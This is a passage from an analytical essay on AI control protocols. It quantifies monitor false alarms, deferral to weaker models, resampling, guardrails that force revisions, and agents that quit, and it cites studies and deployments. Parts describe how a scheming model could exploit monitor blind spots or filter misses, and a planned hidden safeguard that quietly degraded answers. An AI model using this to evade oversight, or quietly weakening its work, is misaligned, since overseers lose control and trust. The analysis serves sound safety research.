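Reaching 90% detection takes either the better monitor or twenty times as many reviews. The first 500 extra reviews are the most valuable, raising the first monitor's detection by about seven points, while the last 5,000 raise it by five. If the developer is content with 62% detection, the better monitor can achieve that with about ten false alarms per million actions instead of 500. More than a third of the alarms would then be true, which should help reviewers stay alert.

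Extra staff can also read the same alarms a second time instead of reading more alarms. Suppose each reviewer recognises 80% of the harmful actions they read, and there is time for 1,000 reviews. Reading 1,000 actions once covers 70% of the harmful ones and stops 56% (0.70 × 0.80). Reading 500 actions twice covers 62% but stops 60% (0.62 × 0.96), provided the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each reviewer recognised 95%, reading 1,000 actions once would be better, stopping 66% against 62%. In practice two people often miss the same things, which makes the second reading less valuable.

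A second monitor can also save reviewers time by checking the first one's alarms. Suppose the first has the usual 90% detection and 1% false alarms, and the second keeps 80% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. Together they detect 72% of harmful actions with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, better than the 62% from raising the first monitor's threshold. The 5% has to hold for the harmless actions the first monitor flagged. If the second monitor flagged half of those too, 5,000 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain. Testers therefore need to measure the second monitor on the first one's alarms, since its overall false-alarm rate may be much lower.

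*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) shows that adding a first screen to decide when to call an AI auditor can help or do harm. The auditor alone flagged 81.5% of unsafe runs and 11.8% of safe ones. Adding the screen initially lowered detection to 37.0% and raised false alarms to 13.2%. After tuning, the combination had 72.8% detection and 5.9% false alarms and used less than a third as many tokens. Neither the tuned combination nor the auditor alone is better on both rates. If ten runs in a million were harmful, the tuned combination would find about seven of them and raise about 59,000 false alarms.

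A monitor given more information can miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in a simulation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the logs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When the monitor could also read the other model's full reasoning, it missed 51%. Without the false-alarm rates, it is unclear whether the monitor had become less accurate or only needed stronger evidence to raise an alarm. A developer could fix only the second problem by lowering the threshold. According to Exame, the institute also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would make them less effective at monitoring one another.

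Developers can use false alarms to improve a monitor. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) returns to Axelsson's argument and recommends analysing false alarms as thoroughly as true ones. If 300 of the 500 false alarms came from one routine backup job, teaching the monitor to recognise that job would free 300 reviews for other alarms. The developer would have to check that the monitor could still detect harm hidden in the backups.

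Srikumar and Nguyen suggest concentrating monitoring on the riskiest deployments, which raises the base rate of harmful actions in the work that reviewers see. Suppose only 50,000 of the million actions touch systems where a catastrophe is possible, and all ten harmful actions are among them. With 500 reviews, the developer can accept a false-alarm rate of 1% on those 50,000 and detect 90% of the harmful actions, without a better monitor or any new staff. But if two of the ten were among the unmonitored actions, the expected number of detections would fall from nine to about seven.

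They also describe how network engineers save effort by recording only one data packet in 1,000. Random sampling works well for estimating the rate of ordinary mistakes, because they recur. But if a scheming model needs only one harmful action, a one-in-1,000 sample has a 99.9% chance of missing it.

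## The cost of using a weaker model or asking again

The alarm threshold sets how much honest work the monitor flags, and the loss from each flag depends on what happens to the flagged work. Under deferral, a weaker model takes over and fails at some tasks that the stronger one would have finished. Resampling keeps the stronger model on the job but takes more computing and time.

### The flagged share times the gap

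Let q be the share of honest tasks that the monitor flags. Let g be the gap between the models on those tasks, meaning the untrusted model's success rate minus the weaker model's. Deferral changes nothing on the unflagged tasks, so the whole loss comes from the flagged ones:

loss of usefulness = q × g.

If the monitor flags 5% of tasks, deferral lowers overall success by 1 point when the gap is 20 points and by 3 points when the gap is 60.

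The gap in this formula is the gap on flagged tasks, and the average gap over all tasks can be a poor substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of tasks are easy, with a gap of 15 points, and 10% are hard, with a gap of 65. The average gap is 20 points. If the monitor flags 2.5% of the easy tasks and 27.5% of the hard ones, it flags 5% overall, and the average gap suggests a loss of 1 point. The real loss is

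0.90 × 0.025 × 15 + 0.10 × 0.275 × 65 ≈ 2.1 points,

because more than half of the flagged tasks are hard.

Monitors may well flag hard tasks more often, since hard tasks tend to take more actions and each action can trigger a false alarm. If a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of flagging each harmless action, a task with 10 such actions has about a 1% chance of at least one flag, and a task with 500 has about a 39% chance.

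A stronger model also tends to lead by the most on long tasks. Anthropic claims that the lead of its model Claude Fable 5 over the company's other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog that quotes Anthropic's own test report, gives scores on a coding test called FrontierCode. Fable 5 beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 by 46.3% to 34.3% on the main set of problems and by 29.3% to 13.4% on a harder subset, so the gap widened from 12 points to about 16. The gap can't keep widening forever, because on tasks that neither model can do, it is zero and deferral loses nothing.

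Testers can measure g directly by letting both models finish every task that the monitor flagged in the honest runs. If the monitor flags 5% of a thousand tasks, the comparison has only 50 tasks. With success rates of 80% and 60% on those tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 9 points, treating the two models' results as independent. The formula multiplies the gap by 0.05, so this error adds less than half a point of uncertainty to the overall loss.

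### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

The closest large deployed case is Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Its safeguards are meant to prevent misuse by users, not scheming by the model. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, and Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead of Fable 5. The flags depend mostly on the topic of a conversation, whereas a control monitor checks the model's work for signs of sabotage. But both affect honest users in the same way, by sending a share of the work to a weaker model.

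Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would flag some harmless requests. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions in its own early traffic involved any fallback, but the formula uses the share of work, not the share of sessions. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, explains that after a flag, later turns in the same conversation can go straight to Opus 4.8. Suppose exactly 5% of sessions fall back, on average halfway through. If all sessions are equally long, 2.5% of the work goes to Opus 4.8. If the flagged sessions are four times as long as the others, the share is 8.7%.

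Some benchmarks triggered the fallback more often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded it on 9% of the tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on 9% of the questions in its own knowledge test, but on only 2% of its test of practical office work. The rate across its whole index of ten tests was about 8%, mostly on science questions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's, because science questions are much more common in the index than in ordinary use. Since the rate depends on the mix of tasks, a developer can't assume that a flagged share measured on someone else's mix will apply to its own.

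The benchmarks also show how much better deferral is than discarding flagged work. Vals AI, another testing firm, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8's answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Each refusal can lose at most one correct answer, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

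The fallback seems to have lost little accuracy, even with that many questions going to the weaker model. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with looser safeguards to vetted users, as Claude Mythos 5. A forum thread on Anthropic's *System Card* gives its GPQA Diamond score as 94.1%, only about a point above Fable 5's score with fallback. The two figures come from different testers, so the exact difference means little. Still, the small gap suggests that Opus 4.8 answered most of the flagged questions about as well as Mythos 5 would have, which means g was small even though q was large.

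Comparing the two versions of the model on the same test measures q × g without measuring either factor separately. The first three rows of the table come from the forum thread and are second-hand. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 announcement of the next version.

| Coding test | Stricter safeguards (Fable) | Looser safeguards (Mythos) | Difference (points) |
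|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, version 5 | 80.0% | 80.3% | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, version 5 | 95.0% | 95.5% | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, version 5 | 84.3% | 88.0% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 |

Differences of half a point could easily be due to chance. If the safeguards account for the entire 5.1-point difference on Terminal-Bench 4.0, they changed the outcome of at least 5.1% of the tasks. In that case, if they lowered the score on flagged tasks by 50 points, they would have affected about 10% of the tasks. The safeguards may lower scores by somewhat more than these differences, since Mythos 5.1 has safeguards of its own.

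### How the rate changed after launch

The launch figure of under 5% soon became outdated. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on it after a report that researchers had got around its cyber safeguards. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. It said some of these flags are deliberate, because it sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and that it had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

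Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, but Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. By then, flagged questions went to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, and this should also have narrowed the gap between Fable 5 and its fallback model.

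An 85% fall in fallbacks may not reduce lost usefulness by 85%. The update mainly stopped fallbacks on everyday health and school-level questions, which a weaker model can often answer well, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. As a hypothetical example, suppose that of every 100 fallbacks before the update, 85 were on elementary questions, where the weaker model is 2 percentage points less accurate, and 15 were on research questions, where it is 40 points less accurate. Those fallbacks would lose 85 × 0.02 + 15 × 0.40 = 7.7 correct answers. Ending all the fallbacks on elementary questions would lower the loss to 6.0, a reduction of only 22%.

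For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities with the model. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, but that is a different quantity. Allowing requests that used to count as risky reduces interventions even if the classifier makes as many mistakes as before.

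### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Users can see all the fallbacks described so far, but Anthropic originally planned a hidden restriction on requests to help develop the most advanced language models. According to its system card for Fable 5, the model would identify such requests and limit its own effectiveness on them without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

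After an outcry, Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. Hiding the safeguard allowed it to be narrower, so Anthropic could ship quickly with very few false positives, but the company now calls this the wrong trade-off.

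By the formula, the hidden safeguard would have reduced average usefulness by only 0.03%, even if every affected answer had become worthless. The critics were worried about the users whose answers weren't altered. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that a visible safeguard must affect many more requests, but argues that users can't work with the suspicion that someone is quietly altering their results in unknown ways. If that suspicion led all users to spend an extra 0.1% of their time rechecking answers (an invented figure), the loss would be more than three times the loss from the altered answers. A score on honest tasks would miss this loss, because it measures the model's output, not users' trust in it.

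Hidden safeguards also make the loss of usefulness harder to measure. Artificial Analysis could count fallbacks because the system reported them. If a safeguard silently weakened answers, an outside tester would see only a lower score and could not tell whether the safeguard or the model caused it.

### Fallback in later models

Anthropic kept the visible form for its later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* gives the following rules.

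| Type of flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Developing advanced language models | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no fallback | Blocked, with no fallback |

Anthropic's apps notify the user when they switch to a weaker model, and they label which model answered. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The safeguards may then flag the conversation again if it still contains the original request. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

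When several agents share a job, Bricken and colleagues explain, a flag changes the model only for the agent that received it, and the rest stay on Fable 5. Splitting a long job among agents can therefore reduce the share of work that falls back to the weaker model. Software that calls the model directly gets no fallback unless its programmer asks for it in every request. If the programmer forgets, a flagged request is refused instead of passed to the weaker model, and the loss on that task rises from the difference between the two models' success rates to the stronger model's full success rate.

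Changing models mid-conversation also takes extra computation, because the second model has to process everything said so far. Anthropic normally charges 1.25 or 2 times its base input price to store the processed conversation, but for fallbacks from Fable 5 it charged only a tenth of the base price. The discount lowers the customer's bill, but a developer that runs a deferral protocol on its own models still pays for all the computation.

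The timing of the check matters more. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task of its index at $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Suppose these are rough prices for a strong and a weak model, and a protocol defers 5% of tasks to the weak one. If it flags them before the strong model starts, deferral saves about 5 cents per task on average. If it flags them after the strong model has finished, as a control monitor that judges completed work always does, the developer pays for both attempts and deferral adds 9 cents per task on average.

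### Asking the same model again

Resampling has its own formula. Suppose the monitor flags each draw (each attempt at the task) independently with probability f, and the protocol keeps asking until one passes. Let N be the expected number of draws. The first draw always happens, and with probability f the process starts over, so

N = 1 + f × N, which gives N = 1 / (1 − f).

At f = 0.2, N is 1.25, so 1,000 tasks take about 1,250 draws. The extra computing is about 5% at f = 0.05 and 100% at f = 0.5. The delay varies between tasks. At f = 0.2, 80% of tasks pass on the first draw, while 4% need three or more.

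It matters a great deal whether the protocol repeats an action or a whole task. Suppose a task has 50 actions and the monitor flags 1% of them. Repeating only the flagged actions adds about 1% to the work. If a flag instead sends the model back to the beginning of the task, the expected number of actions is

(0.99^−50 − 1) / 0.01 ≈ 65,

which adds about 31%. And if the monitor reads the work only at the end and rejects the whole attempt for any flagged action, the model needs 1.65 complete attempts on average.

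All of this assumes that flags occur at random, but often the task itself causes the flag. For example, a request to delete old customer records may look suspicious however the model words its commands, in which case asking again adds cost without producing a result. Fable 5's customers had a similar problem. Bricken and colleagues warn that if a refused request is sent back to the same model, it will be refused again because the flagged content is still in the conversation.

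The same overall flag rate can lead to different numbers of draws and unfinished tasks. Suppose the monitor flags 20% of first draws and the protocol allows three draws per task. If flags are independent across draws, the average is 1.24 draws per task and only 0.8% of tasks end without a result. If the monitor instead flags every draw on one fifth of the tasks and none on the rest, the average is 1.4 draws and 20% of tasks end without a result. Testers can tell these cases apart by running the flagged tasks a second time. If the monitor flags about 20% of them again, the flags are close to random. If it flags nearly all of them, the flags are caused by the tasks themselves.

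This also determines whether resampling is cheaper than deferral. The table uses the earlier invented figures for a month of 1,000 tasks, with $40 for each correct result, $2 of computing per attempt and a 90% success rate. It also assumes that the monitor flags 5% of first attempts, the gap on flagged tasks is 20 points, and the weaker model's computing costs nothing. The protocol in the third row resamples once and then defers.

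| Response to a flag | Cost if flags are random | Cost if the tasks cause them |
|---|---|---|
| Defer at once | $400 | $400 |
| Ask again, up to twice | about $110 | $2,000 |
| Ask again once, then defer | about $120 | $500 |

Most of the $2,000 is the value of 45 correct results that nobody receives. In both cases, asking once and then deferring costs slightly more than the cheapest choice, which makes it attractive to a developer who doesn't yet know why the monitor raises alarms.

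Resampling can also lower quality when correct work looks more suspicious to the monitor than incorrect work. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time, and the monitor flags 22% of its correct answers but only 2% of its wrong ones, or 20% of all answers. Among the answers that pass, 0.90 × 0.78 / 0.80, or about 88%, are correct. Resampling has therefore lowered accuracy from 90% to about 88%, and drawing more samples won't help.

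### Agents that must revise their actions

A protocol can also tell the model why it flagged an action and ask for a better one. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much usefulness honest agents lose when this happens. In the strictest configuration, a second model predicts the consequences of each action before the agent takes it. If the prediction looks too risky, the guardrail blocks the action and returns feedback, the agent proposes a revision, and the guardrail checks that too. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four agent models in two simulated environments, one for digital office work and one for household chores. The table gives task completion, as a score out of 100 with partial credit for the office work and as the percentage of tasks completed for the chores.

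| Agent model | Digital work, no guardrail | Digital work, guardrail | Chores, no guardrail | Chores, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.6 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 88.1 | 88.2 | 96.2 | 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 85.7 | 77.3 | 98.7 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 89.8 | 85.2 | 97.5 | 94.0 |

Task completion fell in six of the eight comparisons, by 3.6 points on average in the digital work and 2.9 in the chores. The larger effect was on computing, which a success score doesn't measure. The average number of tokens per task rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 in the digital work (6.3 times as many) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 in the chores (3.2 times as many).

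The resampling formula helps explain how the bill gets so large. If each check uses k times as many tokens as proposing an action, the total is

(1 + k) / (1 − f)

times the cost of an unchecked agent. With a check as long as the proposal (k = 1), an agent uses twice as many tokens even if the guardrail never blocks anything, and 2.5 times as many at f = 0.2. Zhao and colleagues count the tokens for the predictions, the repeated history and the revisions together, so the totals don't show how much comes from checking and how much from asking again.

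In the digital work, the extra computing improved the agents' adherence to safety rules by 3 to 10 points for all four models. In the chores, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three. These scores measure accidents and rule-breaking by agents doing ordinary work, so they are not safety scores in the sense of S.

In a further test with the Qwen model, Zhao and colleagues kept the guardrail's verdicts but replaced its explanations with unrelated text. Completion in the digital work was 10.5 points lower than with the real explanations. An honest agent apparently needs to know what was wrong to fix it, which gives informed revision an advantage over blind resampling. When the researchers reversed the guardrail's judgements, so that it tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones, completion dropped to 13.7. This is an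 extreme example of how honest work suffers when most alarms are false and the agent can't proceed until one of its revisions passes.

### Agents that may quit

A developer can let the agent quit a risky task and explain its concerns to the user, instead of passing the task to a weaker model. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri et al., 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, such as managing a bank account or a smart lock. Each model worked under three sets of instructions: one that didn't mention quitting, one that allowed it, and one that required it when the agent couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored every run from 0 to 3 on both safety and helpfulness.

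Allowing agents to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. Requiring them to quit in risky situations raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues call this a highly favourable trade-off and recommend adding quit instructions to existing agents.

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 understates the loss for models that quit often, because it includes models that hardly ever quit. Under the strictest instructions, five of the six open models quit fewer than 9% of tasks, and all five scored slightly higher for helpfulness than before. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.03 without quitting once, so changes of that size must have a cause other than quitting. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 on average. GPT-4o quit 58% of tasks and lost 0.31, while GPT-5 quit 12% and lost 0.06.

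Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks and lost only 0.015 points of helpfulness on a scale that goes up to 3. If quitting had scored zero, and the abandoned tasks would otherwise have earned the average score, it would have lost about 0.76. It probably lost so little because of how the tasks were designed. All 144 had instructions that left out something important, and the simulator steered events towards trouble. Even without quitting, most models scored around 1 for helpfulness, which corresponds to "some small chance" of having done what the user wanted. The scoring rules also give credit for a clear explanation or a necessary question. For example, an evaluator should reward a model that stops to ask which of two Bitcoin addresses to use.

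On a clear task that the agent would have completed, quitting loses nearly all of the task's value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of a developer's tasks are clear, and that the agent would complete 90% of these but needlessly quits 3%. Quitting then lowers overall success by 0.95 × 0.03 × 0.90, or about 2.6 percentage points. A benchmark made up entirely of ambiguous tasks can't measure how often an agent needlessly quits clear ones. Bonagiri and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other settings, and they describe quitting as a coarse response that an agent could often replace with a question. Whether the agent quits or asks, a person has to respond, so some of the loss is in staff time rather than in the model's success rate.

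## Choosing a point on the frontier, and moving the frontier

The frontier excludes options that nobody should choose, but the developer still has to pick one of the rest. The right choice depends on how likely scheming is and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of the work.

### A decision rule

Let V be the value of the work at full usefulness (U = 1). With p for the probability of scheming and L for the loss from a catastrophe, as before, a simple rule is to choose the option with the highest value of

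(1 − p) × V × U − p × L × (1 − S).

The first term is the expected value of honest work, and the second is the expected loss from scheming. V, L and S must cover the same period, such as a year of use.

Suppose a safer option gains ΔS of safety and loses ΔU of usefulness. Moving to it pays if p × L × ΔS is larger than (1 − p) × V × ΔU, which means

L / V > ((1 − p) / p) × (ΔU / ΔS).

The last factor is the trade-off rate between neighbouring options on the frontier. The table applies the rule to the invented five-option example, where A is the untrusted model with no checks, B and D are protocols, and E is the trusted model alone.

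| Move | Trade-off rate | Pays if L/V exceeds (p = 1%) | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.25 | 25 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| B to D | 1.15 | 114 | 10 | 2.7 |
| D to E | 2.86 | 283 | 26 | 6.7 |

If a year of full usefulness is worth $10 million and p is 1%, the developer should run the model without checks only if a catastrophe would cost less than about $250 million. Protocol B is best from there up to about $1.1 billion, and D up to about $2.8 billion. Above that, the developer should use the trusted model alone.

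People who disagree about p may still agree on what to do. When L/V is 50, someone who puts p at 1% will choose B and someone who puts it at 30% will choose E. When L/V is 1,000, both will choose E, and so will anyone who puts p above about 0.3%.

Very high stakes make the rule sensitive to small errors in S. With p = 1% and L/V = 10,000, an error of 0.01 in the safety score changes the result by V, the value of all the work. E wins easily at those stakes, but only because testers assume its S is exactly 1. If its true S were 0.93, the same as D's, D would be better.

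The rule also understates the value of E because it leaves out useful work done when the untrusted model is a schemer. Under E, the trusted model does all the work, so the work is just as valuable in that case. At p = 1%, correcting for this lowers the last threshold from 283 to no less than 274. At p = 30%, the correction could reverse the choice, because if a schemer's work were worthless, E would beat D however small the loss from a catastrophe.

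A developer with a fixed minimum for safety may choose differently from one who follows the rule. The rule never selects option F, at (0.95, 0.70), because a random choice between D and E can score higher on both safety and usefulness. But a developer who needs S to be at least 0.95 and won't choose at random would prefer F to E, since F is more useful.

### Better techniques and larger safety budgets

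Shlegeris calls the amount of usefulness a developer will sacrifice for safety its *safety budget*. In the Redwood Research essay on efficient trade-offs, he distinguishes raising this budget from improving the techniques. A better technique pushes the frontier outward, so the same sacrifice yields more safety, while a larger budget moves the developer along the existing frontier. Small increases allow ordinary safety measures, and very large ones may mean not training or deploying a model whose risks the developer can't reduce.

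In the five-option example, a developer willing to give up at most 0.10 of usefulness can choose B, with S = 0.80. A second developer, willing to give up 0.20, can choose D, with S = 0.93. Now suppose researchers invent protocol H, with S = 0.95 and U = 0.85. The second developer can switch to H and get more safety while giving up less usefulness, but H exceeds the first developer's limit, so the first developer stays with B.

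A better technique can lead a developer to accept less safety. When p = 1%, a developer who follows the decision rule and whose L/V is 300 chooses E before H exists and switches to H once it is available. Safety then falls from 1.00 to 0.95, while usefulness rises from 0.60 to 0.85. For a developer whose L/V is 100, H raises safety from 0.80 to 0.95. Both developers are better off by their own standards, but anyone who cares more about safety than the first developer does may regret the invention of H.

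Shlegeris describes two kinds of developer that the idea of a budget applies to. One, the "rushed reasonable developer", has the same values and beliefs as the person who wants safety, but has to deploy anyway, perhaps because a dangerous rival is close behind. This developer already wants the most safety for each unit of usefulness. Shlegeris points out that making it more capable can increase its safety budget. If each further gain in capability is worth less than the last, a developer with a long lead loses less by slowing down. He expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

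Evidence about scheming also helps this developer. Suppose L/V is 50 and p is 1%, made up of a 10% chance that the true risk is 10% and a 90% chance that it is zero. Without more evidence, the best choice is B, worth about 0.84 of V. If the developer could first learn which case holds, it would use A when the risk was zero and E when it was 10%, for an average of about 0.95 of V. The developer gains this value with the same protocols by using its budget only where it is needed.

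In the other case, which Shlegeris calls "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risk, but people who care more have some influence over the developer. Usefulness then means value by the developer's standards, and safety means value by the standards of the people pressing for it. If they disagree only about how likely scheming is, evidence may persuade the developer. Staff can also negotiate, for instance by threatening to quit. If the developer agrees to give up usefulness up to a fixed total and lets the staff choose the measures, the staff will pick the ones that add the most safety within that limit.

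### Pressure from people with other priorities

Shlegeris himself objects that this picture fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The developer then tries to satisfy those people, and the measures that do so may not be the ones that reduce risk the most. In an example with invented numbers, two measures each reduce usefulness by 0.05. One raises S by 0.10 but is hard for outsiders to check, and the other raises it by 0.01 and is easy to inspect. A developer worried about an inspection might well choose the second.

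In principle, a regulator could avoid this problem by limiting the total risk of an AI takeover and letting the developer find the least burdensome way to stay under the limit. Shlegeris thinks this is unlikely. He expects AI companies to impose takeover risks of something like 10% or 20% a year, and he thinks governments that believed this would take far more drastic action. So if a company reported that its risk was below a legal threshold, he would doubt the assessment before he doubted the threshold. The objection requires only that the people applying pressure judge safety differently, so it doesn't depend on his forecasts.

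For that reason, Shlegeris recommends weighing how easily people can get companies to adopt a measure as well as how much usefulness it sacrifices. A request may succeed because it is simple to understand or verify, or because an influential group likes it. He thinks control has an advantage here because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than they can evaluate alignment. He has also become less hopeful about a few insiders adding safeguards that require little sacrifice, and now puts more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

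### Reserving costly safeguards for critical tasks

Competition limits how much usefulness a developer can sacrifice on every task, because customers can move to a rival that sacrifices less. A developer could instead reserve the most expensive safeguards for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. If actions otherwise cost the same, making 0.1% of them 100 times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost. The extra money could pay for many repeated checks, or for a different model that people had vetted much more thoroughly.

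The calculation assumes the developer knows which actions are critical. Suppose 0.1% of actions are critical, and a filter flags 90% of them but also 1% of ordinary actions. The filter sends about 1.09% of all actions to the costly safeguard, and the total cost rises by 99 × 1.09%, or about 108%. To keep the increase below 20%, the filter could flag at most about 0.11% of ordinary actions.

Misses matter even more, because a scheming model can look for them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the stronger safeguard stops 99.9% of attacks and the ordinary checks stop 80%. If the model can't tell which 10% of critical actions the filter misses, the overall chance of stopping an attack is 0.90 × 0.999 + 0.10 × 0.80, or about 98%. If it can tell, it can attack only through those actions, so worst-case S is 0.80, the same as with the ordinary checks alone.

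A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by letting only a few tightly guarded agents change a critical system. Companies usually handle payments this way, giving a few employees access to the bank account and having everyone else send requests. The permissions then determine which actions get the extra safeguards, so the developer doesn't need a filter to predict which actions need them. But the other agents must wait for their requests, and the developer must make sure that no other route to the system exists.

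The critical work is harder to confine when a company is developing the AI itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. For Astra, its most capable line of models, the monitoring covers every use with tools. Detectors that use little computing check everything and pass suspicious work to automated investigators that use more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored, though it says this varies substantially between kinds of work. Even if the detectors used no computing, an investigator that used 100 times as much computing as the work it examined could examine only 0.2% of the monitored work within a 20% overhead.

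### Whether training trade-offs are fixed

How far better techniques can move a frontier depends partly on whether safety and usefulness have to conflict. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) provides some evidence by training four small open models on the 144 simulated tasks that Bonagiri and colleagues used to study quitting. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin but doesn't give the new dose. Before this training, one model guessed a dose and scored 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

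Plaut collected 3,888 runs from 27 models and paired runs whose scores differed by at least two points. Plaut then trained each model to favor the higher-scoring run in each pair. Some models were trained on pairs chosen by safety score, some on pairs chosen by helpfulness score, and some on both, either one after the other or using the average of the two scores. Plaut tested the trained models on tasks they hadn't trained on, using a different AI judge from the one that scored the training runs.

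The models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Training on both scores at once gave another point on the same line. The order of training mattered. Training for safety first and then helpfulness kept 84% of the safety gain, measured against a model trained only on helpfulness, while the reverse order kept almost none of the helpfulness gain.

These results don't show that an agent must give up helpfulness to be safe. In the training data, a run's helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01). GPT-5.1, which supplied some of those runs, averaged 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B's 2.25 and 1.39. An agent could often score well on both by looking up the missing information before it acted. The training data included runs that did this, but the four models didn't learn to imitate them. Plaut used only one training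 method and one benchmark, and had far fewer pairs for training on both scores at once, so a better method or more data might have succeeded.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of when training has to give up capability for safety. It assumes that a model represents safety and each capability as directions in a space with many dimensions. Training moves the model's internal state by at most some distance M. If α is the angle between the safety direction and a single capability direction, the largest safety gain for a capability change of C is

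C × cos α + sin α × √(M² − C²).

At right angles, training can gain the full M of safety with no change in capability. At 120 degrees, it can gain about 0.87 × M without losing any capability, but gaining the remaining 13% lowers capability by 0.5 × M. As with the five options, the first part of the safety gain requires much less sacrifice than the last.

Young defines the alignment tax rate as cos² α, or its equivalent for several capabilities. Squaring discards the sign, so the rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, even though pushing for as much safety as possible raises capability at 60 degrees and lowers it at 120. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but a developer also needs the sign to know whether pushing for safety lowers capability.

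The theory divides the tax rate into two parts. One is permanent and comes from real overlap between safety and a capability. The other comes from fitting many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, and is about n / d for n unrelated capabilities and d dimensions. With 100 such capabilities, this second part would fall from 0.10 to 0.01 as the model grew from 1,000 to 10,000 dimensions, but it wouldn't fall if the number of capabilities grew as fast as the number of dimensions. Young proposes checking this by plotting the tax for each task against model size. Earlier experiments fit the theory, but Young doesn't count them as evidence for it because other theories would fit them too.

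Plaut and Young both study training. A control protocol does not change the model, and its frontier can move for reasons neither considers, such as the monitor raising fewer false alarms.

### Uncertainty about an agent's bias

The decision rule treats the model as either scheming or honest. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how tightly to restrict an agent whose bias may be larger or smaller. The setup is abstract, but it can describe an AI agent that decides how much to spend on each job. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows the right amount but prefers to spend b more. The developer doesn't know b, and its loss is the squared difference between the amount spent and the right amount.

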